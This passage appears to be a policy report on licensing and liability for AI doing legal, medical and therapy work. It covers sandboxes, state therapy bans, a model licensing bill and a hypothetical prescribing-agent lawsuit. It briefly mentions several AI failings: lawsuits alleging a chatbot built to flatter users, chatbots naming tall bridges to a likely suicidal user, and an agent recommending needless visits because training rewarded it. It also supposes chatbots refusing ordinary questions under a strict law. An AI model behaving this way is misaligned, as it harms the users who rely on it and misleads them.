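The program was also hard to run. It usually had two full-time employees and a volunteer board that met once a month. The working group concluded that two staff were not enough. By comparison, the state AI office behind Utah's medical pilots had five staff and, by the working group's count, had regulated only three companies. The group also noted that vetting included no outside experts in technology or the relevant areas of law. Vetting sometimes took a long time, and changes to the sandbox's structure discouraged investors.

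SixFifty's experience suggests another reason for companies to stay outside the sandbox. The legal software company applied early but ended up operating entirely outside it, relying on disclaimers to reduce its legal risk. Disclaimers cost almost nothing and regulators rarely prosecute anyone, so a company had little reason to spend months on an application. A sandbox can attract companies only if operating without its permission is risky or the permission is valuable. Doctronic had a stronger reason to seek Utah's approval, because a pharmacy won't fill a prescription unless an authorized prescriber is responsible for it.

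Consumers made very few complaints relative to the number of services the sandbox's software companies provided. The working group drew few conclusions from this because the data were limited and nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary law firms. Clients may also not realize they received bad legal advice, at least until they lose a case.

The sandbox will end in the fall of 2027. The working group doesn't think the possibility of a fully autonomous legal service is enough reason to extend it. If such a service applies for permission, the group suggests that the court work with the state AI office.

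### Authorizing firms

#### Arizona

In most states, Rule 5.4 of the lawyers' conduct rules bars nonlawyers from owning a law firm or sharing its legal fees. Arizona abolished the rule in 2021. Its supreme court now licenses alternative business structures, which are law firms that nonlawyers may partly or fully own. Each must have a lawyer responsible for compliance. The accounting firm KPMG won approval for a law firm in Arizona in 2025.

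Arizona changed who may own a law firm but largely kept its rules on who may practice law. An AI company there can own a firm, hire the lawyers and build its agent into their work, which it usually couldn't do with a medical practice. The lawyers still have to supervise the agent. Clients keep confidentiality, malpractice claims and the right to complain to the bar, which they would lose with a chatbot covered only by a disclaimer.

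It is unclear whether Arizona's system has lowered prices or given more people access to legal help. An interim report in the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) calls the system resource-intensive and says there are no known published figures on access. The committee still advised Utah against abolishing Rule 5.4 completely.

#### England and Wales

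England and Wales reserve only a few legal activities for authorized people, such as conducting litigation, arguing in most courts, and preparing certain property and probate documents. Giving legal advice generally isn't reserved, so a company may offer a legal chatbot without a license, but it can't call the chatbot a solicitor.

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield, an AI service for collecting unpaid debts of up to £10,000, as a law firm. Garfield needed authorization because it takes claims to court as well as writing to debtors. Its software sends letters, starting at £2 for a polite reminder, and can prepare the documents for a small claim. The client must approve each step. The software may not propose case law, because it might invent citations.

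The regulator described Garfield as the first firm to provide legal services through AI, but the firm's solicitors are still accountable for everything the software produces. One of its founders, a solicitor, planned to check every output at first and only a sample later. Unlike someone who asks an unregulated chatbot about a debt, Garfield's clients are protected by the firm's professional insurance and, if eligible, can take complaints to the Legal Ombudsman.

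Utah's working group decided against listing reserved acts in this way because it thinks technology is changing too fast. This is a weak objection to the English list. Starting a lawsuit has the same consequences whether a person or an agent does it, so the list doesn't need rewriting each time AI improves.

The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) proposes something similar for the United States, as one of three options. Companies and nonlawyers could provide legal help outside the courtroom as long as they did not present themselves as lawyers. The other two options are an exception for vetted AI tools and a sandbox. The first option would go furthest, because much of a lawyer's license would then protect only the title.

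### Compared with a lawyer, or with no help?

People who want to loosen these rules usually compare AI with having no help at all, while their opponents compare it with a lawyer.

The first group can cite a large unmet need for legal help. In one survey cited by the National Center for State Courts, 66% of Americans had faced a legal problem within four years, and only 49% of the problems had been resolved. Courts enter default judgments in debt cases at rates as high as 95%, typically because the defendant never responded. Even a mediocre answer drafted by a chatbot might be better for the defendant than losing automatically. Volunteers could not fill the gap. To give every household with a legal problem some help, American lawyers would each have to increase their free work from about 30 hours a year to more than 900, according to Bednarz and colleagues.

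Supporters can also point to the American automobile clubs of the early 20th century, which provided legal services to their members and handled tens of thousands of claims a year. Bar associations drove them out of the business during the Depression, although the law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone found no documented evidence that the clubs had harmed consumers. However, the clubs' members dealt with human lawyers, so the example is better evidence about the bar's motives than about software.

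The other side has evidence that help with paperwork can be much less effective than full representation by a lawyer. In a randomized trial in a Massachusetts district court, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) studied tenants facing eviction who had all received some help with forms. About two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the rest. A companion trial in a housing court found no clear difference. Both trials tested help from people, not software, and neither included a group that got no help, so they can't show whether a good program is better than no help at all.

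AI tools also vary widely in quality. Bednarz and colleagues report that use of a Los Angeles court's traffic tool more than tripled after the court connected it to users' own citations. They also report that a family law chatbot that lacked case-specific facts was only 60% accurate, too unreliable to release. The National Center for State Courts, which favors reform, says that few legal AI systems have been rigorously studied. Bednarz and colleagues concede that evidence on how consumers fare is limited.

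Both comparisons leave out the burden on other people. Dela Torre's filings were expensive for Nippon Life to answer, and overloaded courts make other litigants wait. Colorado's conditions at least address abuse of the courts, whereas the Texas disclaimer only warns the user. "No help" is also the wrong baseline for many users, since some would otherwise have hired a lawyer and many of the rest can now ask ChatGPT for free. It is therefore often more useful to compare a specialized legal tool with a general chatbot. That comparison strengthens the case for letting specialized tools operate, provided they are more accurate.

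The right comparison for an AI tool also depends on the type of case. Colorado justifies its exclusions by risk, but they also match fairly well where lawyers are available. A poor defendant facing prison has a right to a free lawyer, so an AI tool might replace a better option. Most tenants facing eviction have no such right, and Colorado's policy lets software help them.

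## Should AI be barred from licensed work, or licensed to do it?

Legal regulators have mostly looked for ways to let software do legal work, but several state legislatures have reserved psychotherapy for people. Illinois and Nevada passed laws against AI therapy in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) still listed the same seven that November. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have let a company get a license to treat patients with AI and no clinician, but they failed.

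### What the therapy laws forbid

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they need the client's written consent if the software works from a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or talk with clients the way a therapist would.

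Three other laws show how much the details vary: Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), Vermont's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) and Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026).

| State | What a company may not do | What a therapist may use AI for | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy that no licensee conducts | Scheduling, billing, notes, and draft treatment plans the therapist approves | Up to $10,000 per violation |
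| Nevada | Offer AI "specifically programmed" for mental health care, or claim its AI can provide it | Administrative work, including notes | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies, discipline for therapists |
| Vermont | Offer mental health services that no mental health professional provides | Any tool that meets federal privacy rules, if the professional reviews and approves the service | Suits by the state or by users, discipline for professionals |
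| Colorado | Claim its AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a therapist | Administrative work, notes and tracking symptoms; therapeutic conversation only if the therapist takes part live | Consumer protection law for companies, discipline for therapists |

In Colorado and Tennessee, the new rules for companies mainly cover what the companies claim, although journalists call all seven laws bans. Whether a company in Colorado may offer conversations with the AI still depends on the state's older licensing law. Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Rhode Island's law, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles the one in Illinois.

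The rules for therapists also differ by state. Suppose a therapist wants a chatbot to guide a client through anxiety exercises between sessions. Nevada forbids it, and Illinois probably does too, because the chatbot would be giving the client therapeutic guidance. Vermont allows it if she reviews and approves the service. Colorado exempts "therapeutic homework," as long as the tool doesn't diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly states that it is no substitute for clinical care.

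Parts of the Illinois law are oddly drafted. It forbids therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states," which could rule out software that flags suicidal remarks in a transcript. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the limits on using AI don't apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the same definition would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

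Colorado exempts products that the FDA has authorized to deliver behavioral health interventions, but only if they don't treat mental health disorders. The exemption may cover very little, because treating a disorder is the usual reason to seek authorization. Vermont counts psychotherapists who are on a state roster but have no license as mental health professionals. A company there may therefore offer therapy from a person who never qualified for a license, but not from an AI system, even one that has performed well in trials.

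#### Enforcement

Illinois doesn't seem to have brought a public case under its law. Pennsylvania's suit over the chatbot character Emilie, the best-known state action against an AI posing as a clinician, relies on an ordinary medical practice act. White reported that the suit grew out of a state task force that had been looking for such chatbots since February 2026.

The laws have affected some companies anyway. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that Ash, a therapy app, was turning away users in Illinois with a message urging them to email their legislators. Another company, Earkick, changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care." Illinois and Nevada both exempt self-help products that don't claim to offer therapy, so a company may be able to comply by relabeling its chatbot without changing what it says to users.

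California nearly joined these states. SB 903, the bill that would have let AI score a screening questionnaire but not interpret the result, passed the Assembly 74–1 and the Senate 40–0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Both margins exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature hasn't overridden one in more than 40 years.

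### Is a ban on AI therapy justified?

Therapy is a good candidate for a ban on AI because patients in crisis are poorly placed to judge advice, and nobody else sees the conversation. Moore and colleagues (2025) tested this risk in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They told chatbots that the user had just lost a job and wanted to know which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters. Some, including one sold for therapy, named bridges. A therapist should recognize that the user might be suicidal.

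A ban is also cheap to administer, since the state doesn't need staff who can evaluate an AI system. Supporters would still allow some uses of AI in clinics. In a press release, the office of Senator Padilla, the California senator behind SB 903, accepted AI as a tool for licensed professionals but said "it cannot be the professional itself." Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's law, testified to a committee that the question was how AI would be used in mental health care, not whether it would be.

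The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that such laws could deny people a safe and effective treatment. The best evidence for this is a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, significantly more than in the waiting group.

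The trial doesn't show that Therabot can work unsupervised. Staff read its messages after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response. The trial also compared Therabot with waiting for treatment, not with a human therapist. But many people who want therapy can't get it, so waiting is a realistic alternative for them.

The main problem with Nevada's law is that it bans AI "specifically programmed" for mental health care, which would include Therabot, but probably not general chatbots such as ChatGPT, even though people also tell them about their depression. The law therefore bans the products whose makers had the most reason to plan for a suicidal user. Vermont's wording is broader, but the state would still have to show that a general chatbot offers mental health services.

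Illinois and Nevada also have no exemption for research, so running a trial like Therabot's there would be legally risky. Vermont allows AI services as part of an approved study, and Colorado exempts research overseen by an ethics board. If a state bans AI therapy because there is little evidence for it, the state should at least allow studies that could provide that evidence.

As with other licensing rules, SB 903's supporters include the professions that would benefit. Its sponsors included California's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The board, which licenses therapists, supported the bill on condition of amendments. The safety concerns could still be valid, and these groups could easily show that safety is what they care about by backing an exemption for research.

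### Claims, and answers that count as practice

Other laws let AI do the work but forbid presenting it as a licensed professional. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their advertising and software may not use terms that imply a licensed person is providing health care. The state's health licensing boards can enforce the rule, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation.

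Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which users talk to as they would to a friend (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). These laws commonly ban misrepresenting licensed services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine start in 2027.

Such rules are easy to apply because a regulator only has to read what the chatbot wrote. But like Pennsylvania's suit, they hardly affect general chatbots.

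A New York bill, S7263, would go much further. It would bar chatbot owners from letting their chatbots give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law, medicine, engineering and several other professions. Users could sue for their actual losses, and recover their legal fees if the violation was willful. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defense. Like other bills from the 2025–26 session, it lapses at the end of December unless it becomes law.

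A clear disclaimer is enough under the Texas rule on legal software, but it would not be under New York's S7263. The bill's great advantage is that it covers the chatbots people actually use. But it would penalize good answers as well as bad ones, though a user who got a good answer would rarely have losses to sue over. A cautious company would probably have its chatbot refuse specific questions about leases or medicines from users in New York, including those who can't afford a professional.

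China has a narrower ban, on automatic prescriptions by AI. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules for online medical care forbid them and require the treating doctor to write each prescription personally. Utah's second-stage renewals would break such a rule.

### A license for the company

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures, is the most detailed proposal for licensing AI. It would require a company to have a license for any AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a human supervising each case, and for most AI that does so under supervision.

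Suppose a company has an agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs without a doctor. The company applies to the state's licensing division with proof of malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and the name of a licensed physician who will act as medical director. Anyone who owns 10% or more of the company has to pass a criminal background check.

The division's director has 30 days to say what is missing from the application and another 90 days to decide. An ethics review can add 30 days. If the director misses the decision deadline, the company gets a temporary license by swearing that it meets the requirements. The temporary license lasts 90 days, or until the director decides.

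A company's first license is provisional, normally for at least two years. During that time, the director can limit the agent to certain counties or conditions, cap the number of patients, or have doctors review its first cases. To get a full license, the company must show that the agent performs at least as well as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty. The company can ask for the full license early if it has clearly met the benchmarks.

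The agent could order tests and prescribe any drug in its approved scope except controlled substances. Health insurers couldn't refuse to pay for a service just because AI provided it, if they would have paid a human for it. They would still decide which services to cover. The bill would also limit some damages during the provisional period.

The Cicero Institute argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, so states can only choose whether it operates inside or outside the health care system. This is a strong argument against the therapy bans in particular. A patient of a licensed company would have an insured provider with a duty of loyalty, and the company couldn't show her advertisements during treatment. Someone who asks a general chatbot about her blood pressure has none of these protections.

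#### Where the model bill is weak

However, the bill would not cover most medical chatbots either. It exempts AI that advises patients directly about preventive care, chronic illness and non-critical conditions, provided the patient is expected to decide what to do. A large share of the health questions people ask chatbots fall under this exemption.

The bill also makes safety rules hard to adopt. A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do would need the votes of six of the nine members of an advisory board, plus written findings that it is the least restrictive way to address a proven risk. The board would have four seats for clinicians, one for the public and four for people with expertise in fields such as AI or health technology. Four votes would be enough to block such a rule, so the technology experts could do it by themselves, as could the clinicians. Because the bill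 presumes that AI services are allowed, a deadlock would favor the company.

This partly solves the problem of professionals voting to protect their own income, but employees of AI companies also have income to protect, and the bill doesn't stop them from filling the expert seats. An earlier version from January, *The AI Medical Services Act* by the Cicero Institute, would have created an independent board of 11 members. In the August version, the division's director makes the final decisions on licenses.

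The provisional license's limits on location and patient numbers have a large gap. A company may treat any consenting patient in the state if a physician attests to a special need, such as a life-threatening illness, multiple chronic conditions or living in an area with too few clinicians. These patients have the most to gain from quicker access, but those with life-threatening illnesses are also the most vulnerable to an agent's mistakes. The director could still require doctors to review their cases.

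The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that drafts model laws, has posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. A member submitted it as a draft, and ALEC deletes drafts that its legislators don't approve.

### What carries over from a human license?

A license for a person combines several checks. Some of these checks work at least as well for an AI agent, but others depend on things only people have.

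#### Exams and supervised practice

Alon Bergman's proposed federal license would start with exams like those doctors take. Eric Bressman, who criticized Utah for not demanding data on refills, has also suggested that AI pass licensing exams first. Such exams are no longer hard for AI to pass. ChatGPT scored at or near the passing mark on the US medical licensing exam in early 2023, and models have improved greatly since.

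Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of competence for an AI than for a person. A medical school graduate who can answer written questions about chest pain can usually talk to a patient who has it, but an AI may do the first well and the second badly. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Three chatbots given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots about those problems named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases, no better than people who used other sources. The chatbot users often left out important details or misunderstood the answer.

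Those models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what the patient left out. A regulator could check by testing the agent on simulated patients who forget to mention things. That would be a much better test than a written exam, which wouldn't show this.

The Cicero bill's standard, performance at least equal to a careful human's, is better in principle, but showing that an agent meets it takes a lot of data. Suppose doctors make a serious error in 1% of cases and the agent in 0.5%. A trial would need about 4,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The first two stages of Nolla's acne pilot in Utah cover up to 600 patients, with no comparison group. A company with a popular product could collect enough cases within weeks, but someone would have to check them all for errors.

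The supervised practice used in licensing people also suits AI. The Cicero bill's provisional license and Utah's staged pilots do much the same for AI as residency does for a new doctor.

#### Character and the fear of losing a livelihood

Licensing boards ask applicants about criminal convictions and past discipline because competent people may still harm clients if they are dishonest. The Cicero bill applies background checks to the company's owners, the medical director and the official who signs its filings. These checks can keep out a known fraudster, but a regulator learns little from them about whether the agent will admit a mistake, or whether it will recommend an unnecessary visit because its training rewarded that. The regulator would have to test the agent for such behavior, for example with cases where the honest answer costs the company money.

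Penalties for an AI agent's mistakes can deter the company that owns it by threatening its revenue, but only if they are large enough. A doctor who loses her license loses nearly all her income. A large technology company might hardly notice a fine of $10,000, or even the loss of one state's license for one product. Those penalties would matter more to a start-up that sells only a prescribing agent. But a company can pay for harm that would bankrupt a doctor, so it has reasons to invest in safety that don't depend on the license.

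#### Revocation

Suspending a license would work faster for AI than for people. One order could stop every copy of a dangerous agent in the state, while a board that finds a common error among doctors has to persuade thousands of them to change.

The same feature could make regulators reluctant to act. Colleagues can usually take a suspended doctor's patients, but suspending an agent that manages 200,000 people's prescriptions could leave them all without care on the same day. The Cicero bill requires a plan for moving patients' data to a new custodian within 72 hours, but moving the patients themselves would be harder. A state that licenses such agents should probably also require backup clinicians, or let the agent keep renewing existing prescriptions while the state investigates.

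#### Updates

A competent doctor is nearly always still competent the next day, but an overnight update can change how an AI agent answers every patient, even if the company's name and license stay the same. A change to an outside supplier's model could have the same effect without the licensee intending it.

The Cicero bill requires annual performance reports, provides for suspension if "model drift" makes care less safe, and limits the agent to uses the company has validated. But it doesn't clearly require a company to repeat its tests before releasing an update. Companies must keep a record of every version for two years so that auditors can replay a decision. The record can leave out parts the company can't access, such as another company's language model, even though an agent built on that model may have used it to make the decision.

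The FDA takes a more practical approach to medical devices by letting a company describe in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. A state license for an AI agent could work the same way. It would name the tasks and the approved version, and the company would test each update on the same set of cases before releasing it. If the agent's results got worse, the company would keep the old version.

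### The medical profession's position

The American Medical Association says AI can't be licensed as a physician. That is correct under current law, which requires a medical degree and supervised training, but it leaves open whether a state could create a separate license for companies, as the Cicero Institute proposes. The association represents physicians, so it also has an obvious interest in the answer.

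State medical boards have mostly treated AI as something a docter uses. In 2024, guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards, held that physicians remain responsible for the care they give with AI and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. This approach works when an agent proposes a treatment, but when an agent acts alone, there may be no physician who made the decision, and the boards generally have no power over the company that provides the agent.

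The Cicero bill would give its licensing director exclusive authority over licensed AI companies, and no other board could restrict their services. A medical board like Utah's, which objected to the state's renewal pilot, could still discipline doctors for their own misconduct, but not for working with a licensed agent. Giving the boards a formal role in setting the performance tests would make more use of their expertise without letting them veto a competitor.

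### Federal law

It is doubtful whether federal drug law allows an AI to prescribe, even with a state license. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, would explicitly allow it if the AI has permission from both the state and the FDA. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025 after earlier versions had failed. Unless it is enacted, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

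One of the state licenses in the Cicero bill is for AI services that don't rely on FDA approval, on the theory that they are medical practice and not devices. An agent with only that license would not qualify under H.R. 238. A company that wanted its agent to qualify under both bills would still have to go through the FDA, so it would save less time than the state's deadlines suggest.

#### Would preemption reach licensing?

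Congress could also override the states' rules on AI. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by a vote of 99–1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal law to preempt them. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed a general preemption law.

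The House moratorium shows how such a law might treat licensing. It covered state laws that restrict AI systems, but exempted general laws that treat AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. Nevada's AB 406 singles out AI, so it would have been easy to challenge. Illinois could have argued that its main rule, that only licensed professionals may provide therapy, applies to everyone. The state's limits on how therapists use AI would have been harder to defend. The moratorium also exempted laws that streamline licensing to help people adopt AI, which might have protected a law like the Cicero bill.

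Even if a federal law overrode Nevada's ban on AI therapy, AB 406, AI therapy wouldn't automatically become legal there. Before the ban, Nevada already required licenses for psychologists, counselors and other therapists, and it prohibited unlicensed people from doing that work. A company offering AI therapy would still have to argue that those older laws don't apply to software, as OpenAI is arguing in Illinois. To remove that obstacle, Congress would have to override the states' licensing laws too. H.R. 238 doesn't do this, because it leaves each state free to refuse.

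FDA approval might give a company another way to challenge a state ban. In 2014, Massachusetts tried to ban Zohydro, an opioid painkiller that the FDA had approved. A federal judge blocked the ban because it conflicted with the FDA's decision that the drug should be available. A company with an FDA-approved AI therapy agent could make the same argument. The state would answer that it was regulating who may practice, a power states have had since *Dent v. West Virginia*. A court would then have to decide whether the agent is more like a drug or a doctor.

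## Who is liable when an AI agent gets professional work wrong?

Whether an agent is more like a drug or a doctor also affects who pays when it makes a mistake. American law has one set of rules for careless professionals and another for defective products, and an agent that prescribes fits neither neatly. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for the problems it causes. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, said it was unclear whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility. She said courts have not settled this, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

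Suppose a retired woman in Utah takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the list of drugs that Doctronic's agent may renew. In March, a doctor at another clinic finds that she has a stomach ulcer. In June, she asks an AI agent to renew the apixaban. The agent can see her pharmacy history but not the clinic's records. When it asks about recent illnesses, she mentions "some stomach trouble." The agent renews the drug for 90 days. Two weeks later the ulcer bleeds badly, and she spends a week in the hospital.

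Whoever she sues, she must prove that better care would probably have prevented the bleeding. This is difficult because stopping apixaban would have raised her risk of a stroke, so a careful doctor might have kept her on it and added a drug to protect her stomach. She would then need an expert to testify that the second drug would probably have prevented the bleeding. If she had never mentioned her stomach problems, the company would also argue that its agent could not have known about the ulcer.

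| Defendant | Claim | What she must prove, besides the cause of the bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor named on the prescription | Malpractice or negligent supervision | The doctor owed her a duty and was less careful than a reasonable doctor |
| Company that runs the agent | Vicarious liability | Someone working for the company was negligent |
| Company that runs the agent | Its own negligence | The company was careless in designing, testing or monitoring the service |
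| Developer of the underlying model | Product liability | The model is a product and was defective |
| Pharmacist | Negligence | The pharmacist missed a danger that was obvious or that she knew about |

### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

If a doctor approved the renewal before it went out, this is an ordinary malpractice case. She took on a duty to the patient by approving it, and the agent's recommendation would not excuse her. Experts would testify about whether a careful doctor would have followed up on the stomach trouble.

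In the last stage of Utah's pilot, however, doctors would read only 5% to 10% of renewals. An unread renewal would still carry the name of a doctor who has never heard of the patient. Malpractice traditionally requires a professional relationship, but some courts have relaxed this requirement. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), Minnesota's supreme court let a family sue a hospital doctor who had only discussed the patient with a nurse practitioner by phone, because he could foresee that she would rely on his decision. A patient could make a similar argument about a doctor who lets a company put her name on prescriptions.

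The patient would still have to show what the doctor did wrong. Experts usually judge a doctor by what other careful doctors do, but doctors have no established practice for overseeing thousands of renewals by software. A doctor who checked the required sample and found no serious errors may have been careful enough. The patient's claim would be stronger if the doctor had approved a protocol that didn't ask about ulcers, or had ignored similar mistakes in earlier samples.

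A claim of negligent supervision usually depends on whether the supervisor trained the assistant properly and watched the work. But the company trains an AI agent and can change it quickly, so the doctor may have had little control over how it behaves. Utah has promised not to discipline named prescribers, but patients can still sue, so the doctor could lose a lawsuit even if she keeps her license.

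### The company that runs the agent

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a doctor on the company's staff carelessly approved the renewal, the company is liable. If she is a contractor, the company may not be liable, unless the patient reasonably believed she was the company's doctor.

If nobody read the renewal, there may be no careless employee. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the program cannot commit a wrong that its owner is liable for. Likewise, a delivery firm pays automatically if its driver runs a red light, but pays for failed brakes only if it was careless about maintenance. A clinic that replaces a doctor with software could therefore reduce its liability for the same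 mistake.

Courts and legislators have started to limit companies' ability to avoid liability by blaming their AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but it still based liability on the airline's own failure to take reasonable care. In California, a law in force since January 2026 (AB 316) bars companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

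The patient's better claim is probably that the company itself was negligent. It decided that the agent could renew blood thinners without seeing medical records, and which answers would send a case to a doctor. A company that skipped the questions about bleeding that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended for apixaban would have trouble showing that it was careful. The patient would also have better evidence than most malpractice plaintiffs, because the agent's logs would record exactly what it asked and how it used her answer.

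Negligence law has a large gap, however. A doctor can't defend a careless decision by pointing to her excellent record with other patients. But a company can argue that it designed and tested its agent carefully, that the agent makes fewer mistakes than doctors, and that a few errors are unavoidable. If a court accepts this, a patient gets nothing even when the agent was plainly wrong to renew her prescription. The patient therefore wants the jury to compare the agent's decision with what a careful doctor would have done, rather than consider whether the system as a whole was reasonable, as the company would prefer.

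### The developer of the model

If the company built its agent on another firm's language model, the patient could sue that firm under product liability, which can make even a careful seller pay for harm caused by a defective product. In many states, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

A plaintiff who brings a product liability claim over an AI model must first show that the model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom guide needed liver transplants after eating what they picked. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, although it suggested that software might be one. In 2020, another federal appeals court rejected a product claim over an algorithm that New Jersey judges use in deciding whom to release before trial, partly because the algorithm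 only provides information and recommendations.

#### How courts have ruled on chatbots

The leading decision for plaintiffs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a teenager's death. Character.AI argued that its chatbot could not face a strict product liability claim because it was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, the judge let the claim proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as extending an approach courts had already used for social media platforms. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review it.

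Many more cases are pending. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026 as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed out a chatbot designed to flatter its users without testing it adequately. Coordination puts the cases before one judge but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

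In another ruling against OpenAI, a federal court refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder-suicide. The ruling also has little bearing on that point, because OpenAI's motion relied on a related case in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

Google and OpenAI still dispute whether product liability law applies to their chatbots. In a suit over a man's suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). No appeals court appears to have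 decided the question.

The woman with the ulcer has a better argument than most of these plaintiffs because a prescription renewal is an order that a pharmacy fills, which is hard to describe as an idea or an expression. A chatbot's advice resembles the text of the mushroom guide.

#### Finding the defect

Even if the model counts as a product, one wrong renewal doesn't prove it is defective. The developer would argue that it sold a general-purpose model, and that the company chose to use it for blood thinners, wrote the model's instructions and tested the result. The law usually protects the supplier of a sound component that someone else builds into a dangerous product. The patient would have a stronger case if the developer had marketed the model for prescribing or helped to build the agent.

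She could also bring a product claim against the company running the agent. The company might reply that it provides a medical service, not a product. Doctronic's executives already describe their AI's work as the practice of medicine. That argument could protect the company from strict liability, but it would make it harder to deny that it owes patients a professional's duty of care.

FDA approval might protect it more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the agency's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Devices that reach the market through the quicker clearance process generally don't get this protection, and an agent operating only under a state waiver doesn't get it at all.

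### The pharmacist

The pharmacist is the last licensed person to handle the renewal, but probably the hardest to sue. In most states, pharmacists don't have to question a prescription that looks normal, because courts assume the doctor has weighed the drug's risks for that patient. Utah's supreme court accepted this reasoning in 2003. But in 2008, in *Downing v. Hyland Pharmacy*, it allowed a suit against a pharmacy that had kept supplying a diet drug after the drug was withdrawn from the market.

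A 90-day renewal of apixaban looks normal, and this pharmacist didn't know about the ulcer. But if no doctor considered the patient's case, the usual reason for protecting the pharmacist no longer applies. In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic describes labeling AI renewals for pharmacists as an extra layer of clinical oversight. A plaintiff could argue that the label should have prompted the pharmacist to ask questions, especially if the same pharmacy had just filled a prescription for ulcer drugs. Pharmacists could end up with a new duty to check the agent's work, without extra pay.

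### Dividing the bill

In Utah, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. Suppose the patient's losses are $400,000, and the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the company, 20% to the model's developer, 10% to the doctor, and 10% to the patient because she didn't mention the ulcer. She can collect $360,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, she also loses its $80,000 share. The jury can't assign fault to the agent, so it must decide which people or companies are responsible for what the agent did.

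### When there is no licensee

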